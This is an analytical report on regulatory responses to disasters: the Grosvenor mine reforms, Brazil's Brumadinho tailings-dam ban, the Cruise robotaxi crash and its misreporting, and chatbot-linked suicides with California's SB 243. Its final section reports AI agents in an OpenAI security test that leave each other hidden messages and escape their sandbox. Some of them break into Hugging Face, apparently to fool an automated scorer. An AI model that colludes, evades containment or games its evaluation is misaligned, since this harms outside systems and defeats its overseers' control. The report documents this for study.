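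The committee's report in February 2023 called for more inspectors, research on production pressure, and an increase in unannounced inspections from about 15% of the total to 25%. In a statement of reservation, its non-government members, including deputy chair Lachlan Millar, objected to charging mining companies more to pay for enforcement and pointed out that RSHQ had carried out only five of its own 30 recommendations. They also argued that if the minister thought a measure was necessary, he should make it compulsory, rather than have the government publish recommendations and then check whether companies had obeyed them. This criticism was reasonable, since the industry had taken well over a year even to say what it planned to do.

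### Who should employ the people responsible for safety

Contractors and labour hire workers (people an agency employs and supplies to the mine) made up 76% of Grosvenor's workforce. The Board also found that some coal workers believed contractors and labour hire workers might lose their jobs for raising a safety concern. It could not tell how common this belief was, but thought it created a risk however many people held it.

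The Queensland Resources Council replied that no research showed that labour hire workers in the state's mines felt unable to speak up. The Mining and Energy Union had some evidence that they did. In its 2019 survey of 1,010 coal workers, 59% of casual workers said they could not raise safety issues without fear of reprisal, compared with about 40% of all respondents. In 2022 the figures were 46% for casual workers and 34% for permanent ones. The union ran both surveys, and 93% of respondents to the first were members, so the gap between the groups is more informative than the totals.

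The union also reported that contractors accounted for 101 of 130 serious accidents (78%) in the state's coal mines from 2020 to 2022. This would show that contract work is more dangerous only if contractors did much less than 78% of the work. RSHQ told the committee that it did not split its injury data by type of temporary employment.

Andrew Iwers, an elected safety representative, gave an example of how the arrangement can blur responsibility. He had seen labour hire workers disappear from his mine after challenging an instruction they thought unsafe. When he raised this with the mine's senior executive, the executive said he was not their employer.

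The question is more pressing for statutory roles, the safety posts that the Act requires mines to fill, because some of the people in them may have to stop production. Someone whose agency could lose its contract may hesitate to do so. Idemitsu argued that new and proposed laws were making it harder to bring well-trained, experienced people into these roles. It was probably referring to Queensland's 2020 decision to make mine operators employ many of them directly, and perhaps to the proposals for new qualifications. Both concerns could be valid, since direct employment gives a safety officer more security but also shrinks the pool of candidates in an industry that relies heavily on contractors.

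Anglo American moved towards direct employment anyway. In 2022 it announced about 200 permanent jobs at Grosvenor, mainly for stability and career development.

### Critical controls become a legal duty

The Board's most important legal proposal was to require every coal mine to identify its critical controls and check that they work. The tyre working group had left this voluntary.

Each tonne of coal cut at Grosvenor released about 25 cubic metres of gas, or about 250,000 cubic metres a day at the Board's safe limit of 10,000 tonnes. On 4 April 2020 the mine cut 28,711 tonnes, which implies roughly 718,000 cubic metres, and it reported a methane event the same day. If managers had treated gas drainage as a critical control, they would have set a minimum standard for it, measured its performance and decided in advance what to do when it fell short, such as slowing production.

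Grosvenor's own investigators had concluded that the drainage system was not a critical control. A legal duty to manage critical controls will therefore achieve little if mines can leave out the inconvenient ones. To address this, the Board recommended that RSHQ audit mines' controls and publish the results, and that mines tell the regulator whenever a critical control failed to meet its standard.

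BHP and its joint venture BMA opposed putting these requirements in the Act. They said the requirements would not suit every situation and would create unnecessary paperwork, contrary to Brady's advice to simplify reporting. They preferred a recognised standard, which they considered more flexible. The Board had recommended both a standard and the legal duty.

The appeal to Brady is not very convincing. He wanted simpler reports so that mines would send in more useful information, and few things a mine could report are more useful than the failure of a critical control. BHP's concern about volume is more reasonable. Queensland's underground coal mines were already reporting about 100 methane events a year when inspectors failed to connect the ones from Grosvenor, so more notices will help only if the regulator gets better at analysing them. To that end, RSHQ has set up a central unit to assess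 incidents and planned software that flags repeat incidents.

Parliament chose the legal duty. Resources Review's *Queensland passes sweeping mine safety reforms* notes that critical controls had previously been voluntary. They now come under three sections of the *Coal Mining Safety and Health Act*:

- Section 30 deals with how a mine achieves an acceptable level of risk.
- Section 62 covers the safety and health management system, the single system each mine must have for managing all its risks.
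- Section 63 covers the plans a mine must have for its principal hazards, which are those that could kill several people at once.

The critical control provisions all started on 1 June 2025, but according to Resources Safety and Health Queensland's *The Resources Safety and Health Legislation Amendment Act 2024*, the industry had a further year to get ready.

| Step | Date | Time since the explosion |
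|---|---|---|
| Board recommends a legal duty | 30 November 2020 | 7 months |
| RSHQ publishes its proposals | September 2022 | 2 years 4 months |
| Government introduces the bill | 18 April 2024 | 3 years 11 months |
| Bill becomes law | 18 June 2024 | 4 years 1 month |
| Critical control duties start | 1 June 2025 | 5 years 1 month |
| Transition period ends | 1 June 2026 | 6 years 1 month |
| Deadline for new qualifications in key safety roles | 1 June 2030 | 10 years 1 month |

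McCullough Robertson's *Overhauling health and safety regulations in Queensland’s resources sector* (2024) describes a four-week consultation on the draft bill. Parliament then took only two months to pass it. Most of the delay came earlier, while RSHQ turned the recommendation into a proposal and then a bill. The bill was 242 pages long and also changed the laws on quarries, explosives, petroleum and gas, so the requirement for critical controls had to wait for a much larger package.

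Six of the Board's recommendations concerned new or amended recognised standards. Queensland had 23 such standards in early 2023, but the committee did not trace Recognised Standards 21 or 22 to the inquiry. In May 2021, the Board asked for a standard on spontaneous combustion, the probable cause of the first blast. That standard was still a draft in September 2026.

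## Brumadinho 2019: a national ban and a global industry standard for tailings dams

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding tailings (mining waste) from Vale's Córrego do Feijão iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The collapse killed 270 or 272 people, depending on the count. Brazil's National Mining Agency (ANM) banned the dam's design three weeks later, whereas Queensland took more than four years after the Grosvenor explosion to pass its critical control duties. An international standard for tailings dams followed in August 2020, but it is not legally binding. Removing Brazil's existing dams of the banned design has been much slower than banning new ones, and 42 remained in July 2026.

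### Why upstream dams are vulnerable

Tailings are what is left of crushed ore after a mine extracts the valuable minerals, usually a slurry of fine particles and water. Mines often store them behind an embankment, which they raise in stages as the reservoir fills. In the upstream method, each new stage sits on tailings already in the reservoir, so the waste becomes part of the dam's foundation. In the downstream method, each stage extends outwards from the first wall. The centreline method raises the wall roughly straight up, so each stage rests partly on tailings and partly on material outside the old wall. Upstream dams are cheaper and take up less land.

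The main danger is liquefaction. If something disturbs loose, wet tailings, the grains shift closer together and squeeze the water between them. If the water cannot escape quickly enough, its pressure pushes the grains apart, and the tailings lose most of their strength and flow like a liquid. An upstream dam can then lose its support almost at once.

About 12 million cubic metres of tailings escaped at Brumadinho. Mining Weekly's *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management puts communities at the forefront* says the mud passed through the mine's offices and staff facilities before reaching houses and farms. ANM's dam safety staff watched a video of the collapse and concluded that it had been too sudden for the emergency plan to work.

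### What Brazil did after Mariana

Brazil had already had a similar disaster in November 2015, when the Fundão dam, also an upstream dam in Minas Gerais, collapsed at Samarco's mine in Mariana and killed 19 people. ANM's *Nota Técnica nº 05/2019* (2019), the technical case for the later ban, lists what the agency's predecessor did in response. In 2016 it inspected 329 dams with help from outside engineers and issued 36 closure orders, half of them because the owner had not submitted a stability declaration. It also made companies give their emergency plans to local authorities. In 2017, after a 73-day consultation, it reissued its dam safety rules and set up an online system for companies to report their fortnightly inspections.

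In July 2016 the agency also stopped considering applications for new mines with upstream dams, but companies could keep their existing dams. The freeze could not have prevented the Brumadinho collapse, because that dam was already decades old.

The other measures depended heavily on companies and the consultants they paid. The German firm TÜV SÜD had certified the Brumadinho dam as stable in 2018.

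### A ban in three weeks

ANM had further reasons to act quickly after the collapse. On the evening of 7 February 2019, Vale reported that its Sul Superior dam no longer had the required factor of safety, which is the ratio of a slope's strength to the forces that could make it slide. Four hours later, ArcelorMittal's dam at Itatiaiuçu entered an emergency level that required people living below it to leave. *Informe Barragens* (2019), a bulletin from the law firm Demarest, reports that federal prosecutors had also recommended a ban on new upstream dams.

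The technical note counted about 84 dams that were upstream or of unknown design, 43 of which could do serious damage if they failed. Its short case against the upstream method cited four recent accidents and argued that no study had shown the method to be sustainable, especially for tall dams built between the 1970s and 1990s. One of the four, Mount Polley in Canada, was a poor example because the dam was not a conventional upstream one and failed because of a weak layer of clay beneath it. The note also shows signs of haste, as two nearly identical paragraphs give different decades for when the method was popular.

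The evidence was still enough to justify a ban. After Sago, American regulators needed months of research to decide how strong a mine seal should be, but ANM could tell companies to stop using a method without calculating anything. It also had a national register of dams, so it knew roughly which companies the ban would affect.

ANM adopted Resolution 4 on 15 February and published it three days later. As with an American emergency standard, the public could comment only after the rule was published. The comment period lasted 30 days.

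The deadlines for removing existing dams drew criticism from both sides. The Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato (2019) reported that some members of Congress thought the deadlines were too generous. Mário Parreiras, a government labour inspector who coordinated a national commission on mining, told Brasil de Fato that three years was too short, because the work needed many studies and the risks were very great. The outlet also reported that a movement of people affected by dams considered the new rules important but insufficient.

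### Deadlines for removing the old dams

ANM soon changed its mind about timing. In August 2019 ANM replaced the first resolution with Resolution 13, which gave larger dams longer. Congress then overrode that schedule with a single date for every dam:

| Rule | Date | Deadline for existing upstream dams |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 4 | 15 February 2019 | 15 August 2021 if inactive, 15 August 2023 if operating |
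| Resolution 13 | 8 August 2019 | 15 September 2022 for up to 12 million cubic metres, 2025 for 12 to 30 million, 2027 for larger dams |
| Law 14.066 | 30 September 2020 | 25 February 2022, unless regulators extend it |

The new law brought the deadline for the largest dams forward by more than five and a half years. Congress may have taken the date from Minas Gerais, whose 2019 law had given companies three years. Under the amended dam safety law, Congresso Nacional's *Lei nº 12.334, de 20 de setembro de 2010* (2010), ANM can extend the deadline if finishing the work on time is technically impossible, but it must decide dam by dam and the environmental licensing authority must agree.

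Extensions were meant to be an exception, but by March 2022 companies had requested them for 90% of upstream dams (ANM, 2022). The register listed 74 such dams in February 2019, and 61 were still on it when the deadline passed.

By July 2026, the number of upstream dams on the register had fallen to 42, according to ANM's *Reporte Trimestral Descaracterização de Barragens a Montante* (2026). The register had listed 81 in total, including some that ANM added after 2019. Companies had completed the required work on 25 of the 39 dams removed. The other 14 left the list because their construction method had changed. For example, one owner in Bahia rebuilt its dam to meet the definition of a centreline dam.

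| Stage in July 2026 | Upstream dams |
|---|---|
| Design not finished | 4 |
| Design finished, work not started | 7 |
| Work under way | 16 |
| Work finished, monitoring under way | 14 |
| Owner says the dam is gone, but ANM has not accepted this | 1 |

The law requires companies to "decharacterise" these dams, so that they no longer hold back tailings or work as dams. Of the 42 dams, companies plan to remove 12 completely and leave a stabilised structure in place of 26. Each stabilised structure needs at least two years of monitoring after the work ends.

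Companies have tended to finish the easier dams first. Of the 14 now under monitoring, 12 took three years or less of construction. But a third of the remaining 42 were at some level of alert or emergency. Vale's Forquilha III and ArcelorMittal's Serra Azul dam at Itatiaiuçu were both at the highest level in July 2025, according to Por Dentro de Minas' *Minas Gerais tem 31 barragens com risco de segurança* (2025). Vale expects to finish work on Forquilha III in December 2035, and ArcelorMittal expects to finish work on Serra Azul in August 2032.

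People below these dams have some protection in the meantime. Before removing each dam, companies were required by Resolution 13 to stabilise it or build a wall downstream to catch the tailings. ArcelorMittal's *Relatório Trimestral* (2026) reports that the company regained a suspended environmental licence for Serra Azul in August 2025, after finishing such a wall.

### What Brazil gained and lost by acting quickly

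The ban on building and raising upstream dams took effect immediately and did not depend on the removal deadlines. The resolutions also dealt with a simpler cause of death at Brumadinho, where the mine's offices and staff facilities were in the path of the mud. Resolution 13 gave companies until 12 October 2019 to move offices, canteens and changing rooms out of the zone where a failure would leave no time for outside help. This measure was cheap and protects workers even if a dam fails without warning.

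Many engineers would object to banning all upstream dams, because a low, well-drained dam in a dry region is much less likely to liquefy than a tall, wet one. ANM could have banned only the dams that failed a test for liquefaction. It took this approach with drained stacks, which are piles of tailings built to let water out. Under Resolution 13, they come under the same rules as upstream dams only if they are susceptible to liquefaction. In July 2026, ANM took a dam at Cajati, in São Paulo state, off the register after its owner converted it into a drained stack and outside consultants found that it was not susceptible.

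But a test would have relied on the same kind of expert judgment that had passed the Brumadinho dam. Inspectors can usually find out how a company raised a dam much more easily than they can check calculations of the strength of its tailings. After two disasters in just over three years, ANM had good reason to prefer the cruder rule.

The hurried deadlines are harder to defend. Dismantling an unstable dam can trigger a collapse, and some owners were still waiting for environmental licences in 2026. Setting a single date for all dams also gave companies no particular reason to start with the most dangerous, and it left an understaffed ANM to assess extension requests for most of the country's upstream dams. *Agência Nacional de Mineração aumenta o número de fiscais de barragens* reports that the agency's dam safety division in Minas Gerais had only four employees before a court settlement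 added 40 specialists nationally, 17 of them for the state.

The penalties had gaps too. Under Resolution 13, the penalty for missing a deadline was closure of the dam, which would not deter the owner of an inactive dam. ANM could also suspend the rest of the mine, and the 2020 law added fines of up to one billion reais, according to ApexBrasil, the national trade promotion agency. Brazil would probably have lost little by banning new construction in February 2019 and then taking about a year to set a schedule for each existing dam.

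### The Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management

Brazil's ban applies only in Brazil, but investors in mining companies own shares in mines all over the world. After Brumadinho, a group of investors led by the Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of Sweden's public pension funds asked companies to disclose details of their tailings dams. In March 2019 three organisations set up an independent review to write a standard. They were the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a network of investors, and the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), whose members are large mining companies. *Global Tailings Review launches new tailings management standard* (Parizot, 2020) reported that the review drew on disclosures from 340 companies.

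The Global Tailings Review launched the resulting *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* on 5 August 2020. Its 77 requirements cover a tailings facility from planning until after closure. A company must appoint an engineer responsible for the design and a senior executive accountable for safety, study where the tailings would go if the facility collapsed, and publish information about the facility.

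The standard allows upstream dams but requires conservative designs wherever a dam could fail suddenly, whatever the trigger. An existing dam can be exempt from design requirements if its engineer decides that an upgrade is not viable and an independent reviewer has examined the decision. The company must then reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

In June 2020, shortly before the standard's launch, environmental and community groups published their own, much firmer guidelines, *Safety First*, which called for a ban on upstream dams at new mines and the closure of existing upstream dams. The standard's rule on consent is also fairly weak. If a new facility may affect indigenous people's rights, the company must "work to obtain and maintain" their consent, which suggests that it could build the facility without their agreement.

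The drafters left some problems to governments because they could not write requirements for them that an auditor could check. One was what to do about dams that no company looks after. The drafters also set no timetable for reporting the results of risk assessments, according to Global Tailings Review's *GTR Launch Questions and Responses* (2020).

### What makes a private standard binding

The global standard states that it does not displace national rules. Inspectors can fine a company for breaching it only if a government has adopted it into law, though companies have other reasons to follow it.

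In 2020, ICMM's members promised to bring their most dangerous facilities into line with the global tailings standard by August 2023 and the rest by August 2025. These members make up about a third of the global industry, according to Mining Weekly's *ICMM members to reveal progress on implementing tailings standard in August*. ICMM makes conformance with its general Mining Principles a condition of membership (ICMM, 2026), so a member that ignored its commitments would risk losing its membership. But a company can avoid this pressure by never joining, and ICMM does not monitor the dams itself.

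Investors can influence some of the companies outside ICMM. The Church of England counted 24 ICMM members and 53 other companies that had committed to the standard. Together they made up about 52% of the market value of the companies it tracked. It warned that the rest were signalling that they were riskier for investors, insurers and banks. UNEP suggests that companies agreeing to independent audits may also get better insurance terms. These pressures are unlikely to sway a private or state-owned company that does not need outside money.

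Public disclosure makes these pressures stronger, because investors and people living near a dam can see which facilities have missed a deadline. ICMM's progress report of November 2025 gives only combined figures, so readers have to find each company's results in its own disclosures:

| ICMM members' facilities, August 2025 | Deadline | Fully conforming |
|---|---|---|
| "Extreme" or "very high" consequences if they fail | August 2023 | More than 80% |
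| "High", "significant" or "low" consequences | August 2025 | 53% to 65%, depending on the class |
| All 836 facilities | | 67% |

The other 33%, about 276 facilities, conformed in part. Up to a fifth of the facilities that could do the most harm were still not fully in line two years after their deadline. Emma Gagen, ICMM's director of data and research, told CIM Magazine in *ICMM reports two-thirds of tailings facilities now in full conformance* that the standard "sets a very high bar". In *GISTM gaining traction* (Haripersad, 2026), she also blamed a shortage of tailings specialists and missing records for older dams. These are believable reasons for delay, and companies sensibly put the most dangerous facilities first. But the percentages measure how far companies say they have met the requirements, not how much safer the dams have become.

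No independent body has checked the figures either. UNEP and the Church of England Pensions Board announced plans for one in January 2023, but the Global Tailings Management Institute was not established until January 2025. Its first chief executive, Ed Toms, started in February 2026. He told CIM Magazine that auditors were interpreting the standard differently and that some of its wording might need to be clearer. The institute still had to appoint auditors and invite companies to sign up, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Global tailings institute advances toward certification rollout with leadership changes*.

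## The Cruise crash and chatbot suicides: AI harms that led to binding rules

Brazil banned a dam design three weeks after the Brumadinho dam collapse. California acted about as quickly in October 2023, taking Cruise's driverless taxis off the road 22 days after one dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. But the suspension applied only to Cruise. The state's motor vehicle regulator took another two and a half years to adopt new rules for every operator, and those rules mostly address other problems. California's law on companion chatbots came sooner, less than 20 months after the death of a teenager who had used one.

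### The collision and what Cruise left out

Cruise was General Motors' self-driving taxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard but ran her over before stopping. It then tried to pull out of traffic with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

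Cruise's software was supposed to either stay still or pull over after a crash, depending on the type of collision. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which Cruise submitted to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the software misclassified this crash as a side impact and commanded the car to pull over.

Cruise contacted three regulators the next day but did not describe the dragging to at least two of them:

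- **NHTSA.** Cruise staff left the dragging out of their spoken summary, and technical problems stopped that part of the video from playing. They sent the agency the full video later that day, but their written reports of 3 and 11 October also omitted the dragging. Cruise corrected the record on 3 November.
- **The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services.** A Cruise employee said by telephone that the car had stopped immediately. The commission asked for video on 5 October and received all of it on 19 October, according to CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).
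- **The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for self-driving vehicles.** The DMV said Cruise had not initially shown it the full video, which Cruise disputed. CalMatters (2023) reported that the DMV received the additional footage on 13 October.

The state regulators seem to have learned about the missing footage partly from other agencies. The CPUC learned that a longer video existed when it met the DMV on 11 October, and the DMV had apparently heard about the missing footage from NHTSA.

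On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing an unreasonable risk to the public and misrepresentation of safety information. That automatically suspended its driverless passenger service too. Financial penalties took longer:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 |

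The CPUC imposed the maximum penalty, $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information (Carrier Management, 2024). The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which is small for a company backed by General Motors. Losing the permits probably mattered much more. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver in California, and General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service.

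Accounts of Cruise's motives conflict. A three-month investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and bad decisions but no intention to mislead regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Prosecutors later charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility for that charge in a deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The CPUC did not have to determine Cruise's intent, because a company can break its rule against misleading the commission by leaving out essential facts, even unintentionally.

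### A recall fixes one company's product

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or equipment must recall them. Cruise filed a recall of 950 copies of its driving software on 7 November 2023, 36 days after the crash. Cruise had spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to learn when the fault might recur, then wrote an update that it said would have kept the car still on 2 October.

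The company installed the update in test cars with human supervisors and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before returning that fleet to service. The driverless fleet never returned to service in California, so nobody there could see how well the update worked in the conditions that had produced the accident.

The recall also changed nothing at Waymo or any other competitor, and in that respect it resembles a Queensland inspector's directive. NHTSA can write safety standards for all new vehicles, but by April 2024 it had written none specifically for self-driving vehicles, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777* (2024).

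### Federal crash reporting before and after Cruise

The main federal duty that applies to many companies at once is to report crashes. NHTSA created it in June 2021, more than two years before the Cruise crash, by issuing a "standing general order" to named manufacturers and operators. The order covers both fully automated driving and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a human supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash.

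NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025:

| | In force when Cruise crashed | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious crash | Within one day | Within five days |
| Update | On the tenth day, then monthly if there is new information | Monthly if there is new information |

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag inflates. For fully automated vehicles, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needs towing. Operators of these vehicles must report most lesser crashes by the middle of the following month. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related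 series of violations.

Cruise had the video on the first day and still left the dragging out of its ten-day report, so its omissions did not result from a lack of time. A five-day deadline may produce more accurate reports than a one-day deadline, but it would be more useful to require video with every serious report, or to have someone at the agency compare the video with the written account, both of which NHTSA had by the evening of 3 October.

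The reports also helped prompt an NHTSA investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. The agency opened it after receiving two crash reports under the order and finding two other incidents in public sources.

The order lasts three years from April 2025 and binds only the companies NHTSA has served with it. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements* describes a plan to replace the order with a permanent rule.

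### California's rules for every operator

The dragging influenced California's later rules less than their timing suggests. Before the crash, San Francisco officials had complained for months about driverless cars stopping in traffic and blocking buses and emergency vehicles. In June 2023 a Cruise car obstructed emergency vehicles responding to a mass shooting, and in August another collided with a fire engine.

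At the time, the DMV could only suspend a permit, revoke it, or leave it in place. After the August incidents, it thought removing Cruise from the roads would be too drastic, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the company's fleet. The crash happened less than two months later.

| Step | Date | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspends Cruise's permits | 24 October 2023 | 22 days |
| Cruise files its recall | 7 November 2023 | 36 days |
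| AB 1777 becomes law | September 2024 | Almost 1 year |
| CPUC adopts reporting rules | 7 November 2024 | 1 year 1 month |
| DMV adopts new regulations | 28 April 2026 | 2 years 7 months |

The CPUC's staff had proposed its reporting rules in May 2023, four months before the crash. Under the CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), operators must describe individual incidents instead of submitting quarterly totals. Companies with full deployment permits must also send the CPUC complete copies of their federal crash reports for collisions in passenger service. Cruise had suggested using the federal reports to avoid duplication. One drawback is that when NHTSA gave companies more time to file in 2025, California's copies presumably arrived later too.

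AB 1777, a state law by Assemblymember Phil Ting, dealt mainly with emergencies and traffic violations. The committee analysing it relied on the city's records of emergency calls and on documented cases of cars obstructing officers or driving away from them. The committee also warned that federal law might override some of the bill, because states generally cannot set their own vehicle safety standards where a federal one exists.

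The DMV then combined AB 1777 with a wider revision of its own rules. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of a closed area within two minutes. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size or the locations, speeds or weather in which it operates, so it no longer has to negotiate cuts as it did with Cruise. The rules also allow driverless heavy trucks for the first time.

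Industry won several changes, though regulators usually met it partway:

| Earlier rule or proposal | Industry's objection | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC: full reports from companies in the pilot programme | Too burdensome before a company charges fares | Full reports only above 300 trips a quarter |
| CPUC: report every time a car falls back to a low-risk state, usually by stopping | Many of these stops are harmless, so report only cars that staff must retrieve | Report stops that need outside help, in detail if they last two minutes or more |
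| DMV: list every route a driverless truck will use | Impractical as fleets grow | No list, but limits on the use of slow local roads |
| DMV: report every time a test driver or the system switches off automated driving | Many of these events are routine | Report system failures in which the test driver takes over |

Ting's bill also lost its provision for traffic tickets. Police can instead send a company a "notice of noncompliance". Mission Local reported that Ting made the change after consulting the highway patrol and the body that runs the state's courts. He argued that billion-dollar companies would treat tickets as a cost of doing business, and that the original plan was legally unworkable. Critics said the companies were getting gentler treatment than human drivers.

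The notices began in July 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), and they have a serious weakness. A company that receives one must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger. But California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out that police do not have to send the DMV a copy and that the rules set no specific penalty for the violation itself. After Cruise, it seems unwise to rely on a company to pass on evidence against itself when police could easily send the DMV a copy directly.

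None of the main changes requires a car to check for a person underneath before it moves. That safeguard remains a software update at Cruise, which no longer runs taxis. The new rules might still have helped on 2 October 2023, because rescuers could have reached Cruise's remote staff quickly and the DMV might already have restricted the company's fleet.

It is too early to say whether the new controls work, but the best evidence so far shows why California wanted them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and waited 53 minutes on one call. The 30-second requirement started the following July, so a similar power cut would now be a good test of it.

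### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

The chatbot cases reached lawmakers through the courts. Companion chatbots are programs that people talk to for company, role-play or emotional support. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, had used one such service, Character.AI, for about ten months when he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot playing a romantic partner, that it had engaged him in sexual conversations, and that the service had not directed him to help when he mentioned suicide.

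Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork. His parents sued its developer, OpenAI, in August. They alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but that the company had neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

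Both companies announced changes as soon as the families sued. Character.AI introduced a pop-up directing users to a crisis line almost eight months after Setzer's death. A year later, it said it would stop letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and added parental controls in September 2025.

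No jury tested Garcia's allegations, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026.

### What SB 243 requires

State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and Garcia testified in favour of it. Supporters relied heavily on individual cases like hers. They had nothing like the explosion tests behind the American rules on mine seals, so they could show that a serious harm was plausible but not which safeguard would best prevent it. The Raine lawsuit was filed about two weeks before the legislature's final votes and probably added to the pressure.

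| Step | Date | Time since Setzer's death |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues | 22 October 2024 | 8 months |
| Padilla introduces SB 243 | 30 January 2025 | 11 months |
| Governor signs it | 13 October 2025 | 19½ months |
| Main duties start | 1 January 2026 | 22 months |

SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. This probably includes ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. Its main controls fit the two cases unevenly:

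| Control | Setzer's case, as alleged | Raine's case, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to AI if they could reasonably think otherwise | Limited help, since the service already carried a warning that characters' words were made up | Little help, since he knew what ChatGPT was |
| Have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer users at risk to crisis services | Directly relevant | Referrals alone did not work, so the result would depend on how well the protocol blocked harmful replies |
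| Remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break | Would not necessarily interrupt frequent shorter sessions | Same limitation |
| Take reasonable steps to stop sexual images, or direct suggestions that a known minor engage in sexual conduct | Might miss much of the written role-play | Not central |

The protocol is the most important of these, but the law leaves its design mostly to the company. That flexibility is sensible while nobody knows which method works best. However, a company could meet the requirement with a system that fails in long conversations, where OpenAI said its own safeguards were weakest. Several protections apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor, so a child who gives a false age may not receive them.

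A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This gives families a right to sue that Queensland's recognised standards do not, but only after the harm has happened.

### What the industry resisted

Technology trade groups argued that early versions of SB 243 defined companion chatbots too broadly and could cover general-purpose assistants. Legislators removed a ban on unpredictable rewards designed to keep people talking, and a requirement for independent audits, before passing the bill. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support because it considered the final version too weak.

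On the day he signed SB 243, the governor vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill might amount to a complete ban for minors. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced that it would stop offering open-ended chat to under-18s, so at least one large company had decided it could operate without doing so.

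A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. Washington's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026, goes further than SB 243 by restricting manipulative techniques that keep minors engaged. The GUARD Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in October 2025, proposed banning AI companions for minors nationwide.

Some evidence suggests that companies can improve how their chatbots respond to people at risk. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a new version of its model gave acceptable replies in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. But OpenAI chose the tests and defined an acceptable reply, and test conversations cannot measure what a distressed person does next.

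SB 243 itself will produce only limited evidence. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. As with Grosvenor's methane reports, a high number could mean more danger or better detection, and the count will not show whether anyone who saw a referral got help.

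## OpenAI's 2026 agent intrusions and the responses in Europe and Australia

California's rules on driverless cars and chatbots followed a serious injury and the deaths of teenagers. Two OpenAI incidents in mid-2026 apparently injured nobody, so they were closer to what are called high potential incidents in Queensland's coal mines. In June an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By early December the European Union was using an existing law to question OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. Australia had promised new legislation after the Medicare breach but had not passed any.

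### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws in software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment designed to keep them off the internet. According to its August technical report, OpenAI also ran the tests without some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full abilities.

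The agents found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software service, and then a way to access the internet. Between 10 and 13 July they used leaked login details and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on its servers and copy four private code repositories.

The best explanation of why the agents did this comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside research group that evaluates AI models. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

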